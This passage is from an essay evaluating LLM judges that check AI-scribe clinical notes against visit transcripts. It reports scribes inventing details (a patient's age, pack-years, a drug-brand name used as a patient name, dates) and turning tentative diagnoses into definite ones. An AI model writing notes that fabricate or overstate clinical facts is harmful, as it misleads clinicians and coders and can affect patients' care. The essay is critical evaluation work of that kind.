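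The experiment could also have tested an intermediate rule, such as the one in the judge prompt that Fox and colleagues use in their own production work. That prompt instructs the judge to accept medical paraphrase, standard abbreviations and light synthesis of stated facts, but to flag a note that presents a diagnosis as established when the doctor was still investigating it. Running a prompt like this on the 100 notes would show how far the rate falls when a judge accepts medical language but still flags overstated diagnoses.

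The choice of model could also affect the result, but Vachhani and colleagues name neither the model that wrote the notes nor the one that judged them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that when both models come from the same family, the judge may miss the errors that family tends to make. This is a bigger danger under the inference-aware criterion. A literal judge mostly has to check the transcript for each claim, whereas an inference-aware judge has to assess what is clinically reasonable, and it may make the same assumptions about that as the model that wrote the note.

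Results can also vary widely between models. Gupta and colleagues planted an invented normal examination finding in each of 40 notes. Their judge caught all 40 when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version of the same check caught none on two other models.

### The annotators and the vendor

Much of the argument relies on the human figure of 10.4%, but Vachhani and colleagues give little detail about how the annotators worked. The most important question is what rule they followed. If they were told to accept any inference a clinician would draw, they were applying the same rule as the inference-aware judge, and their totals should be similar. That would show that the judge can follow the rule about as strictly as people do, but not that the rule is right, because people told to accept only what the patient and doctor said would have rejected more claims.

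The match between 9.1% and 10.4% would also be weaker evidence if the annotators had seen the judge's output, or if the team had adjusted the Stage 2 prompt using the same 100 notes. Vachhani and colleagues call their prompting "calibrated". If they calibrated it against these annotators' verdicts, the fitting would partly explain the match, and the prompt would have to be tested on new notes to show that it works.

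The researchers' employer, Augnito, has a commercial interest in the result, because a rule that cuts the measured hallucination rate by almost three quarters makes its product look much better. Augnito sells software that hospitals can build into their record systems to turn recorded consultations into SOAP notes. It belongs to Scribetech, a medical transcription company that supplies the NHS, according to The Week's *This AI-powered app notes down doctor-patient talks in real time* (2023). Fox and colleagues describe the experiment as one a vendor's research team ran on its own product.

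If the annotators' 10.4% is sound, the literal judge raised a great many false flags, whoever paid for the study. The conflict of interest matters more for what readers can't check, such as the choice of annotators and their instructions. Companies that sell scribes have good reasons to study this problem, since they have the notes and a judge that constantly raises false alarms is no use to them or their customers.

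### Checking the printed example

Readers can compare the stomach-pain note with its transcript. The claims representing Tiers 4 and 5 are a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides (a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics). In the table, they are the only examples of fabrications that both judges caught.

Neither claim is in the printed note. Its family history mentions only peptic ulcer disease, and the only allergy it lists is to penicillin. The claims may come from another version of the note, or somebody may have written them to illustrate the tiers. Either way, they are easy cases because nothing in the conversation makes them likely. They don't test whether the inference-aware judge can reject a fabrication that fits the patient.

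The printed note contains details that the transcript doesn't support. It begins by calling the patient a "54-year-old male", but nobody in the transcript gives his age. Anonymisation probably doesn't explain this, because the transcript has placeholders where names were removed, and a removed age would presumably have one too.

The age could have come from the patient's record. The doctor refers to a chart during the visit, and Augnito's software lets a clinic supply the patient's gender and some free text about their history. The age could also have been made up. The scribes in Fox and colleagues' census had no patient records, and they sometimes filled in a name or a sex that the consultation had not established. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

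If the age came from a chart, the judge needed the chart as well. If the transcript was the only source, both judges should have flagged the age, because a clinician could not infer a man's exact age from his stomach pain.

The note also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. Pack-years are the number of years someone smoked multiplied by the number of packs a day. The man said that he had smoked for about fifteen years, but not how much, so the figure is right only if he smoked about a pack a day. At half a pack, it would be 7.5. The note adds a quantity that the patient never gave, but a judge that accepts translations into medical language might easily pass it because it looks like one.

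A third detail is wrong, and no chart could explain the error. The man said the pain "sometimes" wakes him at night, but the note says it "frequently" does.

The table of verdicts doesn't show either judge flagging any of these three details, but it covers only some of the note's claims, so the judges may have flagged them. A clinician reading the note would have no reason to doubt the age or the pack-years, so these would test the inference-aware judge better than the two fabrications in the table.

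## Medical terms for what patients say in plain words

A judge can't accept every translation into medical language, as the "15 pack-year history" shows. But most translations in clinical notes are harmless, and the literal judge flagged many of the harmless ones. A judge therefore needs a way to tell whether a translation changes the content or only the wording.

The judge can check whether a note has only changed the patient's words by asking whether the patient's statement could be true and the note's false. If so, the note has added something. This is the earlier rule of entailment with background knowledge, with K limited to what words mean and what medicines contain, so the judge doesn't need to estimate what is likely for this patient.

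### Terms that need only a definition

"Emesis" means vomiting. The man had some nausea but no vomiting, so if his account is true, so is "nausea without emesis." "Postprandial" means after a meal, and he said the pain came mostly after he ate. "Dyspnea on exertion" also passes for a patient who gets breathless on the stairs, because climbing stairs is physical effort. A reader can no longer tell whether the patient struggles with a flight of stairs or with a short walk, but the test only detects added information, not lost detail.

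The doctor asked the man about blood in his stool or vomit and about black or tarry stools, and he said there was nothing like that. The note records that he denies hematemesis (vomiting blood), hematochezia (red blood in the stool) and melena (stools blackened by digested blood). All three denials follow from his answer, because ruling out a broad description also rules out any narrower term it covers. But a yes to the broad description may not support the narrower term. If he had said yes to black stools, for example, "melena" would have gone too far, because iron tablets also turn stools black.

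"Retrosternal" is less clear-cut. It means behind the breastbone, but the man said only that the burning "goes up into my chest". If it went up one side of his chest, the note would be wrong even though his description was accurate. The note is very probably correct, since the pain starts in the middle of his upper abdomen, and Vachhani and colleagues count the term as a plain anatomical translation. But they also cite retrosternal burning as a reason to accept reflux disease, so the added detail helps to support a diagnosis.

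The literal judge rejected the terms simply because they didn't appear in the transcript. But the Stage 1 prompt told it to flag claims containing "information that was not directly stated". The word "emesis" adds no new information, so the judge arguably misapplied this instruction. One extra sentence in the prompt, saying that different words with the same meaning count as stated, might have removed these flags without letting through any diagnosis the transcript didn't name.

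### Looking up a symptom

A judge can look up an unfamiliar term. Vachhani and colleagues gave their second judge SNOMED CT, a vocabulary organised by concept, in which each concept can have many names. The glossary page *Synonym*, from SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, defines a synonym as an acceptable way to express a concept's meaning and lists "heart attack", "cardiac infarction" and "myocardial infarction" as names for the same concept. To compare a note with a transcript, the judge looks up the note's term and the patient's term and checks whether they are names for the same concept.

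The *Vomiting* entry in CISMeF, a catalogue from Rouen University Hospital, lists both "emesis" and "throwing up" as synonyms. With that entry, an LLM judge could match "no emesis" to a patient's statement that he hadn't been throwing up.

But some lists of synonyms include terms with different meanings. CISMeF also has an entry for vomiting in ICD-11, the newer edition of the World Health Organization's classification. Its synonyms include "retching" and "hyperemesis". People can retch without bringing anything up, and hyperemesis is severe or persistent vomiting. A judge that used this list would accept "vomiting" for a patient who had only retched. Such a list does little harm when someone is searching for the right code, but a judge uses it to decide whether a statement is true.

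Patients' own words are harder to convert into medical terms. In a position paper that followed discussions in 2017, SNOMED International sorted "patient-friendly terms" into four kinds: exact matches for a term in the vocabulary, synonyms of one (such as "nose bleeding" for epistaxis), terms narrower than the nearest medical concept, and terms broader than it. The writer of a note can safely generalise from a narrower term, but a broader one requires choosing between several meanings, and the patient may not have given enough information to choose.

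The lookup may not show which kind of match it found. At the time, the international release of SNOMED CT had no way to mark a name as broader than its concept. SNOMED International encouraged people to put most patient-friendly terms in separate extensions, partly because the same word can mean different things in different places. It also warned that patients use "headache" and "migraine" interchangeably. If a patient says "migraine" but means a bad headache, a literal judge can't detect the mistake either, because "migraine" in the note matches what the patient said.

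"Dizzy" is a well-documented example of a broad word. In *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient*, Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues (2025) write that traditional teaching divides dizziness into vertigo (a false sense of spinning or motion), near-fainting, unsteadiness and other, nonspecific dizziness. In *Population epidemiological study on the prevalence of dizziness*, researchers in São Paulo asked 831 people which of four descriptions best fitted their dizziness. Vertigo was the most common answer (41%), followed by a floating or light-headed feeling (27%), feeling about to faint (18%) and trouble with balance (14%). A scribe that wrote "vertigo" for all of them would have been wrong for 59% of them.

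That error could affect the patient's care, because doctors have traditionally taken vertigo to suggest a problem in the balance system and near-fainting to suggest one in the heart or circulation. Tarnutzer and colleagues argue that the type of dizziness doesn't reliably predict the cause, but many doctors still ask about it. In one study they cite, more than half of dizzy emergency patients couldn't reliably identify which type they had. Health professionals don't define the terms consistently either, so a judge can't determine which term fits by looking up a definition. If the patient said "dizzy" and nobody asked for more detail, the term in the note should be "dizziness".

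### Looking up a drug

The man takes Zestril, and the note lists lisinopril, which is the same drug, so the claim passes the test. Like the NSAID claim, it relies on knowledge of medicines as well as of English. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, treats the step from brand name to ingredient as a test of pharmacological knowledge and grades it separately from reading. That distinction is fair in a test of what a model can read, but it matters less for a clinical note, because Zestril contains lisinopril whoever takes it.

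Drug databases link brand names to their ingredients. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* describes the American naming system for medicines, which has separate entries for ingredients, strengths, forms such as tablets, and brand names. Labelled links connect the entries. A judge that finds a brand name in the transcript can follow the link to its ingredient and compare that with the note.

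The Stage 2 prompt goes further and tells the judge to always treat brand and generic names as equivalent. This is risky because RxNorm defines a brand name as referring to a family of products "containing a specific active ingredient", and those products can contain other active ingredients too. The sample data in the National Library of Medicine's *RXNORM Source Information* link ibuprofen to Advil Sinus Congestion and Pain, which also contains a decongestant. If the man had been taking that product, a note that listed only ibuprofen would have left out a drug that can raise his blood pressure.

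A related brand, Zestoretic, poses the same problem as Zestril. According to its prescribing information, *Zestoretic PI* (2007), it combines lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. If a patient says "Zestoretic" and the note records lisinopril, the note is true but incomplete. If the patient says "lisinopril" and the note records Zestoretic, the note has added a drug. A judge that treats a brand name and any of its ingredients as equivalent would pass both notes.

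It would do better to compare complete lists of ingredients. Let I(x) be the set of active ingredients in x. The note adds no drug if

I(note) ⊆ I(source)

and leaves none out if the two sets are equal. RxNorm has entries for combinations of ingredients, so it can supply the sets.

Even products with identical ingredients can differ in strength. The SafeMedicationUse Newsletter's *Brand Name Extension* (2018) reports that a Canadian pharmacy gave a customer Coversyl Plus instead of Coversyl Plus HD. Both contain the same two blood-pressure drugs, but "HD" stands for "higher dose". Letters after a brand name can also indicate how, or how often, to take the medicine. RxNorm removes some of these letters from its brand names (Lamisil AT becomes Lamisil) and records the strength and form elsewhere in the entry. A judge should therefore also compare strength and form whenever the patient or doctor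 has given them.

Sometimes the exact product matters even at the same strength. *Brand vs. Generic* (2019) discusses the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL and a generic version, Budeprion XL, both in 150 mg tablets. The American drug regulator, the FDA, considers them bioequivalent, yet the average level of the drug in patients' blood changes differently over time. Naming the shared ingredient, bupropion, in a note is accurate for either, but writing "Wellbutrin" for a patient who takes Budeprion could mislead a doctor trying to work out why the drug's effects have changed. This risk is minor compared with a missing diuretic, and few readers would call the note a fabrication.

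*RxScribe Bench* uses a narrower rule that would avoid most of these mistakes. It accepts another name or spelling for the same substance, a different salt or ester that delivers the same active part, and a broader term that includes the ingredient. It doesn't accept a separately marketed product from the same class, so enalapril would fail as a substitute for lisinopril, another blood-pressure drug.

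### Changes that look like translations

Several phrases in the stomach-pain note fail the test, and nobody needs medical training to see why:

| What the man said | What the note records | How he could be right and the note wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The pain sometimes wakes him | It frequently wakes him | It wakes him once a week |
| He drinks a glass of wine most evenings | He drinks one nightly | He drinks on four evenings a week |
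| He smoked for about fifteen years | He has a 15 pack-year history | He smoked half a pack a day |
| His father had stomach problems, perhaps ulcers | His family history includes peptic ulcer disease | His father had gastritis |

The pack-years have the clearest practical consequences, because they could determine whether the man is offered a lung cancer scan. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended yearly screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years of smoking and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. With 15 pack-years, he doesn't qualify. If he actually smoked a pack and a half a day, he has 22.5 pack-years and qualifies, assuming he really is 54.

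The wine entry records seven glasses a week, but the patient may drink four. That difference could affect a later doctor's advice to him about drinking, though probably not the treatment of his stomach.

The man was also unsure about his father. In the printed transcript his sentence breaks off after "ulcers I", presumably just before "think". The note leaves out this doubt. Fox and colleagues call this "hardened uncertainty". They also checked 53 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of mock British consultations, and found it was the third most common kind of discrepancy, after missing facts and errors. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

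A claim that the note states more firmly than the patient did can also be used to support other claims. Vachhani and colleagues list family history among the reasons for accepting peptic ulcer disease as a valid inference. A judge that relied on the note's version of that history would have stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the patient provided.

Applied rigidly, the test would flag some trivial changes. The man said he took ibuprofen "pretty much every day", and the note reports daily use. He could have missed a few days, so the note might strictly be false, but few clinicians would treat six months of near-daily ibuprofen any differently. The note also says he often took it without food. When asked whether he had always taken it with food, he answered, "Sometimes, but not always." "Often" is a reasonable reading of that, though not the only one. For changes this small, it makes sense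 to also ask whether the difference could affect anyone's decision.

Whether a date passes can depend on the information the scribe had. If a patient says "yesterday", a scribe that has the visit date can safely replace the word with a calendar date. But the commercial scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues received no visit date beyond whatever their own software supplied, and some of their notes contained invented dates. Excluding invented dates and patient identities from the count reduced the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. Some of those errors might not occur in a clinic where the scribe has access to the patient's record.

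The inference-aware judge may miss changes like these. Its prompt tells it to flag any specific frequency or duration that has no equivalent in the facts, but also to accept paraphrases and "terminology upgrades", so it could accept "frequently" as a loose paraphrase of "sometimes". A clearer prompt would tell the judge to apply the test to every paraphrase and flag any that adds a quantity or narrows what someone said. The judge should then flag the pack-years, and also "vertigo" when the patient said only "dizzy".

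### The flags that clinicians overturned

Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence about how often a judge mistakes ordinary clinical wording for fabrication. They work at Suki, a scribe company, but their 40 notes came from ACI-bench, a public collection of consultations with expert-written notes. Three clinicians divided the notes between them and, without seeing the judge's verdicts, labelled each of the 1,878 sentences as benign or as one of four types of hallucination.

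The judge had to quote evidence from the note and the transcript before it classified a sentence. Even so, only 21% of its flags matched the clinicians' original labels. This share, its precision, rose to 57% after adjudication and after counting as correct eight sentences where the judge was wrong only about the type of hallucination.

The real figure is probably between 21% and 57%. A second clinician relabelled ten of the notes and marked more defects than the first had, which suggests that 21% is too low. Gupta and colleagues treat 57% as an upper limit because the adjudication wasn't blind. Given the size of the correction, it is risky to dismiss flags because the wording sounds professional. For example, one note described tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who had come in about pain in the right arm.

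After the corrections, 75 false flags remained out of roughly 175. Six came from mistakes in speech recognition or speaker labelling, including a nonexistent 4 mg dose of the diuretic Lasix. In another four, the judge mislabelled missing content or problems with the note's flow as hallucinations. Most of the rest were ordinary clinical summarising. Gupta and colleagues mention paraphrases of the patient's account, plurals reworded as "bilateral", and the convention for recording a normal examination, but don't count them separately.

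Replacing a patient's plural with "bilateral" usually adds no new claim. If a patient says their knees hurt, "bilateral knee pain" means the same thing, but sore toes wouldn't justify "bilateral" because they could all be on one foot. Other paraphrases of the patient's account need to be checked one at a time. A definition isn't enough to support a normal examination finding, because knowing what "no acute distress" means doesn't show whether the doctor checked for it.

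## Diagnoses the doctor never named

Everything the man with stomach pain told his doctor could be true even if he had neither a peptic ulcer nor reflux disease, and knowing what those conditions are doesn't show that he has them. Both diagnoses therefore fail the test that "emesis" and "lisinopril" passed. The conversation can support them only by making them probable, so a judge has to consider how probable they are and how firmly the note states them.

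### Inference to the best explanation

Doctors often reason from symptoms to a disease in a way that philosophers call inference to the best explanation:

1. Some facts need explaining.
2. A hypothesis would explain them if it were true.
3. No rival hypothesis would explain them as well.
4. Therefore the hypothesis is probably true.

A peptic ulcer, an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine, would explain most of what the man described. Acid irritates the sore, antacids neutralise the acid for a while, and months of ibuprofen weaken the lining's defences. Reflux disease, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet, better explains why the burning goes up into his chest. It could also explain why the pain wakes him at night, since acid rises more easily when he lies down.

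Both diagnoses have alternatives. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach without causing an ulcer, and gallstones can cause pain in the upper abdomen after meals. Many people with similar pain have a stomach that looks normal when a doctor examines it with a camera.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 4, because the best explanation can still be improbable. Suppose that the man has a 40% chance of an ulcer, a 30% chance of reflux alone, and a 30% chance of something else. An ulcer is then the best single explanation, but he probably doesn't have one. Bayes' rule shows what else is relevant:

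P(ulcer | symptoms) = P(symptoms | ulcer) × P(ulcer) / P(symptoms)

When an ulcer fits the symptoms well, the first term on the right is large. But the probability of an ulcer also depends on how common ulcers are among patients like him and how often such patients have these symptoms for any reason.

### The case for accepting the two diagnoses

*Beyond Literal Summarization* treats both diagnoses as valid inferences. The argument for accepting them can be set out like this:

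1. The transcript contains the evidence: the man's symptoms and his use of ibuprofen.
2. Medical knowledge links this evidence to ulcers and reflux.
3. The doctor acted like someone who suspected these conditions.
4. The Assessment section is the place for a clinician's working diagnoses.
5. Therefore the transcript supports listing both conditions in the Assessment.

The first two premises are hard to dispute and make both conditions reasonable candidates. The argument depends most on the third. The doctor mentioned ulcers when ordering the *H. pylori* test, stopped the ibuprofen, and wanted a blood count to check for anaemia, which a bleeding ulcer can cause. It would be strange to do all this without having an ulcer in mind.

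The evidence that the doctor suspected reflux is weaker. The acid-reducing drug treats both conditions, and the advice not to lie down right after eating is standard for reflux, but the doctor never mentioned reflux.

These actions in the transcript can make it almost certain that the doctor was considering an ulcer, but still leave doubt about whether the man has one.

The fourth premise is also sound, because the Assessment normally includes a differential diagnosis. If the note left out the suspected ulcer, a colleague would see a breath test and an acid-reducing drug with no reason for either. The severity rubric that Fox and colleagues use for errors in notes puts omitting a working diagnosis in its most serious category.

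So the argument justifies listing the two conditions only as candidates. Vachhani and colleagues describe them similarly, calling them "working diagnoses" and reflux a "valid differential".

### What the note actually states

The transcript supports the claim that a peptic ulcer is possible, but not that the patient has one. The note's Assessment lists the ulcer in exactly the same way as his hypertension, which was already in his chart, and presents only the infection as uncertain ("rule out H. pylori co-infection"). The word "co-infection" also makes the ulcer sound settled.

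Clinicians arguably know that a diagnosis at a first visit is provisional. A careful colleague who read the whole note would probably work out that nobody had confirmed an ulcer, because the Plan includes an endoscopy (an examination with a camera) if the symptoms persist. But someone who copied the Assessment into a list of the man's conditions would leave out this evidence that the diagnosis was provisional.

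Listing two unconfirmed diagnoses as facts makes the problem worse. Suppose the man has a 50% chance of an ulcer and a 60% chance of reflux, and the two are independent. The chance that he has at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%, but the chance that he has both is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so "ulcer and reflux" would probably be wrong. The real chance of both may be even lower, because once an ulcer explains the pain, there is less reason to suspect reflux.

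The table of verdicts lists the accepted claim as "Peptic Ulcer Disease (NSAID induced)", although the printed note doesn't name a cause. The doctor was still testing for the other common cause of ulcers, so the claim presumes the test result as well as the diagnosis.

The inference-aware judge's instructions don't address any of this. Under the Stage 2 prompt, "a diagnosis need not be explicitly named by the physician to be valid". Once the judge rates an inference as reasonable, it marks the claim as supported and doesn't have to check whether the note should have included "possible". Yet Vachhani and colleagues illustrate their definition of the inference tier with a hedged diagnosis, "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease).

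### The stable angina example

The judge prompt that Fox and colleagues use in production also permits some inference, but it includes an invented case that weighs against inference. A patient has had chest pain for "maybe a year" and has never had heart tests. The doctor orders an electrocardiogram and probably a stress test. The note records a 12-month history of stable angina (chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion because the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood) and gives the Assessment as "Stable angina, awaiting workup."

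According to the prompt, the correct verdict is a flag. The doctor ordered the tests to find the cause of the pain, so a clinician who read the note would wrongly believe the patient had confirmed angina.

By the same reasoning, the judge should flag the peptic ulcer. If anything, the angina note is more cautious, since readers can see from "awaiting workup" that tests are outstanding.

Unlike the angina patient, who never linked the pain to exertion, the man with stomach pain gave a detailed history that fits an ulcer. His doctor also mentioned ulcers and started treatment. These differences make the ulcer more probable, but they don't confirm it. Even a positive breath test wouldn't, because it detects *H. pylori*, a bacterium many people carry without ever having an ulcer.

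The angina verdict is an example in a prompt, while the ulcer verdict came from a judge assessing a note. So comparing them shows that the two standards conflict, but not how often two judges applying them would disagree in practice.

Fox and colleagues' prompt is also slightly inconsistent about certainty. In another invented case, a doctor says that knee pain "could be a strain or early arthritis", and the note records "likely musculoskeletal strain vs early osteoarthritis". The prompt treats this as a match, although "likely" is stronger than "could be". The note does still leave both diagnoses open.

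### How doubt disappears from notes

Clinicians also turn their own uncertain remarks into definite diagnoses, as in the case of the "little contusion". In the 53 British notes, Fox and colleagues found 107 places where a clinician's hedged remark became definite in the note, or about two per note. They judged that 57 of these could change how someone understood or managed the patient's condition. In 45 notes from ACI-bench, they found 56 such places, 36 of them that serious. A language model applied their strict standard, so clinicians might have counted fewer.

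Even if clinicians normally drop hedges in their notes, judges have reason not to let a scribe do the same, because a clinician knows things that a scribe doesn't. A doctor who says "I think you've got a little contusion" may be quite sure and just speaking gently. That doctor can fairly write "contusion", but a scribe that has only the words has no basis for removing "I think".

Language models remove hedges even from written records, where the wording is more deliberate. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 documents from hospital summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" showed how sure the writer was. Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them in plain language for the patient.

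Without special instructions, the models kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve hedges did not fully solve the problem. The three models were fairly small or are no longer current, so today's best models may do better. Some of the measured changes may be labelling errors, because human reviewers found only 82% of a sample of the automatic labels correct.

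Clinicians' corrections to real drafts are another source of evidence. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes across 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. Where clinicians had reworded the draft, they added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed every hedge from 3,135.

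That looks like a correction for overconfident drafts, but the clinicians' replacement text was also longer. In the sections with any hedging, the rate fell from about 5.5 hedging terms per 100 words to 5.3, so much of the increase in hedging terms may reflect the extra words. The list of hedging terms also included "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt.

The most common individual substitution was "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. They also changed "likely" to "possible" 20 times. Neither reverse change was among the ten most common. These numbers are small for such a large dataset, but they suggest that when clinicians correct the stated certainty of a diagnosis in a draft, they tend to lower it.

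### Metformin and diabetes

Adding "possible" isn't always the right correction. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, another scribe company, describes a visit in which the doctor continues a patient's metformin and monitors HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The note refers to diabetes, although nobody used the word. Abridge gives this as an example of a reasonable inference but acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases.

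Diabetes is the best guess, since it is the main reason doctors prescribe metformin. But they also prescribe it for prediabetes, for polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal condition that can cause irregular periods and infertility), and to limit weight gain from antipsychotic drugs. The HbA1c test makes some of these less likely, but it does little to rule out prediabetes, because doctors monitor HbA1c in those patients too.

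If the patient has prediabetes, the note records a disease they don't have. But "possible diabetes" would probably be wrong too. The doctor in the stomach-pain case doesn't know whether the man has an ulcer, whereas this doctor almost certainly knows why the patient takes metformin. Only the scribe is unsure, and a hedge in the note would attribute that uncertainty to the doctor.

The patient's chart would probably settle the question. If the scribe doesn't have access to the chart, it could record the drug and the test and leave the clinician to add the reason. A judge given only the transcript should treat "diabetes" as probable but unconfirmed.

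### A hedged explanation that nobody considered

Hedging also doesn't make a diagnosis supported if the scribe introduced it. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's summary of an online consultation about weight gain. The doctor asked about infertility, and the patient confirmed it. The doctor then looked at a photograph of the patient's skin and diagnosed acanthosis nigricans, a condition that causes dark, thickened patches. The summary added that it is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, "which may explain infertility". An LLM judge labelled the sentence unsupported.

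The inference is medically sound, since acanthosis nigricans is often a sign of insulin resistance, which is common in polycystic ovary syndrome. The summary also hedged it with "may". A judge that checked only whether the inference was medically reasonable and suitably hedged could well accept it.

Neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned the syndrome. The doctor might have asked about infertility because of it, but one question is weak evidence of that, much weaker than ordering a breath test and explaining that the bacterium can cause ulcers. Yan and colleagues warn that a clinician who took the explanation at face value might order hormone tests.

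Those tests might be a good idea, but a reader of a consultation record will assume that any explanation in it came from the clinician. Any suggestion from the software should appear separately, where the doctor can see its source.

In a second example from Yan and colleagues, the summary calls a cough "likely a secondary symptom" of the patient's diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes heavy urination, though the doctor had not connected the two. This error could discourage someone from investigating the cough, and the word "likely" does little to reduce that risk.

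### When symptoms are the only evidence

How reliable a judge's inferences are depends partly on the kind of evidence it uses. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a language model trained on patient records would reveal sensitive diagnoses. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 read notes the model generated and decide whether each attributed a particular diagnosis to the patient. The six diagnoses were depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion.

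A human annotator then labelled 300 of the notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had returned 51 positive verdicts, and the annotator rejected 19 of them. The judge had cited only symptoms as evidence for 18 of the 51, and the annotator agreed with three of these, a precision of 17%. When the judge had cited something more, such as a medication or the diagnosis itself, the annotator agreed with 29 out of 33, or 88%.

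With 18 cases, the true precision of labels based on symptoms alone could plausibly be from 6% to 39%. A larger review also suggests that it is low. A reviewer checked all 1,084 positive labels that relied only on symptoms in generated notes and changed 890 (82%) to negative.

The judge's instructions explain some of these errors. The judge was instructed to count symptoms as positive evidence and to return a positive verdict if a reader could "reasonably guess the patient has the diagnosis". The annotator used a stricter criterion, whether the note described the patient as having it, so the judge may have followed its own instructions well. But "reasonably guess" is close to the "medically reasonable inference" that the Stage 2 prompt accepts, so an inference-aware judge could make the same mistake.

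The result doesn't apply equally to every diagnosis. Low mood and poor sleep have many causes, so they are weak evidence of bipolar disorder. Heartburn and regurgitation are much more specific, and doctors often diagnose reflux from them alone. The evidence for the peptic ulcer goes beyond symptoms, since the man was taking a drug that causes ulcers and his doctor ordered a relevant test. A judge should be most sceptical when a common complaint is the only evidence for a diagnosis.

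### Why one word can change the record

Under American billing rules, a hedge can change how a visit is coded. A coder reads the note after the visit and assigns codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the ICD-10 classification. For outpatient visits, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) tell coders not to code a diagnosis the clinician describes as "probable", "suspected", "rule out", "working diagnosis" or in similar terms. They should code what is known with the most certainty, which may be only a symptom.

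The stomach-pain note lists "peptic ulcer disease", so the coder has reason to record an ulcer. The man's insurance claim, and any research that uses it, would then include a disease that nobody had confirmed. If the note had listed "possible peptic ulcer disease", the coder should have recorded the upper abdominal pain instead. Vachhani and colleagues defend the entry as a working diagnosis, but a coder shouldn't record an ulcer if the note calls it that either.

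For patients admitted to hospital, however, coders treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established, as RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* explains. A hedge may therefore not affect a hospital's bill, but it does affect the bill for a clinic visit, which is what most ambient scribes record.

The wording also affects care. A doctor who believes the man has had an ulcer may, years later, avoid giving him anti-inflammatory painkillers for his knee or aspirin for his heart. If his pain continues, a doctor who thinks the cause is known may be slower to look for gallstones or cancer.

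### Comparing degrees of certainty

A judge should therefore check how certain the note makes a diagnosis sound, as well as whether the diagnosis is reasonable. One simple way is to use three degrees:

- 0: nothing shows that the clinician considered the condition.
- 1: the clinician was considering it.
- 2: the clinician treated it as established.

For a diagnosis d, let s(d) be the degree that the source supports and n(d) the degree at which the note presents it. The note overstates the diagnosis if n(d) > s(d) and understates it if n(d) < s(d).

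For a diagnosis to reach degree 1, the clinician should have named the condition or done something that makes little sense unless they had it in mind, such as ordering a test for one of its causes. This excludes explanations the scribe invented, however reasonable.

| Diagnosis | Source, s | Note, n | Wording that would match the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 2 | 2 | No change needed |
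| Strain or early arthritis of the knee | 1 | 1 | No change needed |
| Peptic ulcer | 1 | 2 | "Upper abdominal pain, possible peptic ulcer" |
| Stable angina | 1 | 2 | "Chest pain, possible angina, tests ordered" |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | 0 | 1 | Leave it out |

Some cases would still be hard. Reflux probably reaches degree 1 because of the doctor's advice about lying down, but a strict reader could reasonably disagree. Diabetes in the metformin case is also hard to classify, because the doctor knows whether the patient has it but the transcript doesn't contain that information. A judge could refer that claim to the clinician.

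The scale is deliberately coarse. Du and colleagues also asked a model to classify expressions of uncertainty directly into five levels, and found that it had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart, which on their scale include "probable" and "possible". With three degrees, a judge doesn't have to separate those two, though it would also miss a change from "could be" to "likely". Someone would need to test whether judges can apply even this scale reliably.

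Reporting overstated diagnoses separately from invented ones would also help, because they need different corrections. In the stomach-pain note, the fix is to add "possible" before "peptic ulcer disease". A repair loop given only the judge's rejection might delete the diagnosis instead.

The inference-aware judge's 9.1% would probably rise if the judge also checked certainty. If a typical note has forty claims, and the judge currently accepts two that state unconfirmed diagnoses as facts, flagging those two would add five percentage points.

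## Care steps and examination findings nobody mentioned

Medical knowledge can make a diagnosis probable because diseases cause symptoms in fairly regular ways. It is weaker evidence for a Plan entry or an examination finding, because these depend on what one doctor decided or did. In the stomach-pain note, the literal judge flagged claims of both kinds that the inference-aware judge accepted.

### Recommended, intended and done

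A note can blur three different statements about a care step X:

- Recommended: guidelines or ordinary good practice call for X in a case like this.
- Intended: this doctor has decided on X, perhaps only under some condition.
- Done: X took place.

Only "recommended" follows from medical knowledge. To accept that a doctor intended something or did it, a judge needs evidence from the visit.

Doctors are more likely to intend a step that is recommended. But suppose that 70 of 100 doctors order a recommended test, and a scribe adds the order to the other 30 notes. Those 30 notes are wrong, and a search of the notes for missed tests would find none of the 30 patients who went without one.

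The Stage 2 prompt in *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts any plan goal or intention "consistent with a described treatment action", so it doesn't separate the three statements. That standard is easy to meet. Starting the man on an acid-reducing drug is consistent with referring him to a specialist later, but also with trying another drug.

Vachhani and colleagues write that the retrieved reference material can confirm that a plan entry follows guidelines. However, the sources they name are a clinical vocabulary, a disease classification and drug data, none of which is a treatment guideline. The judge probably relied on what the model had learned about guidelines in training.

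### A non-penicillin regimen

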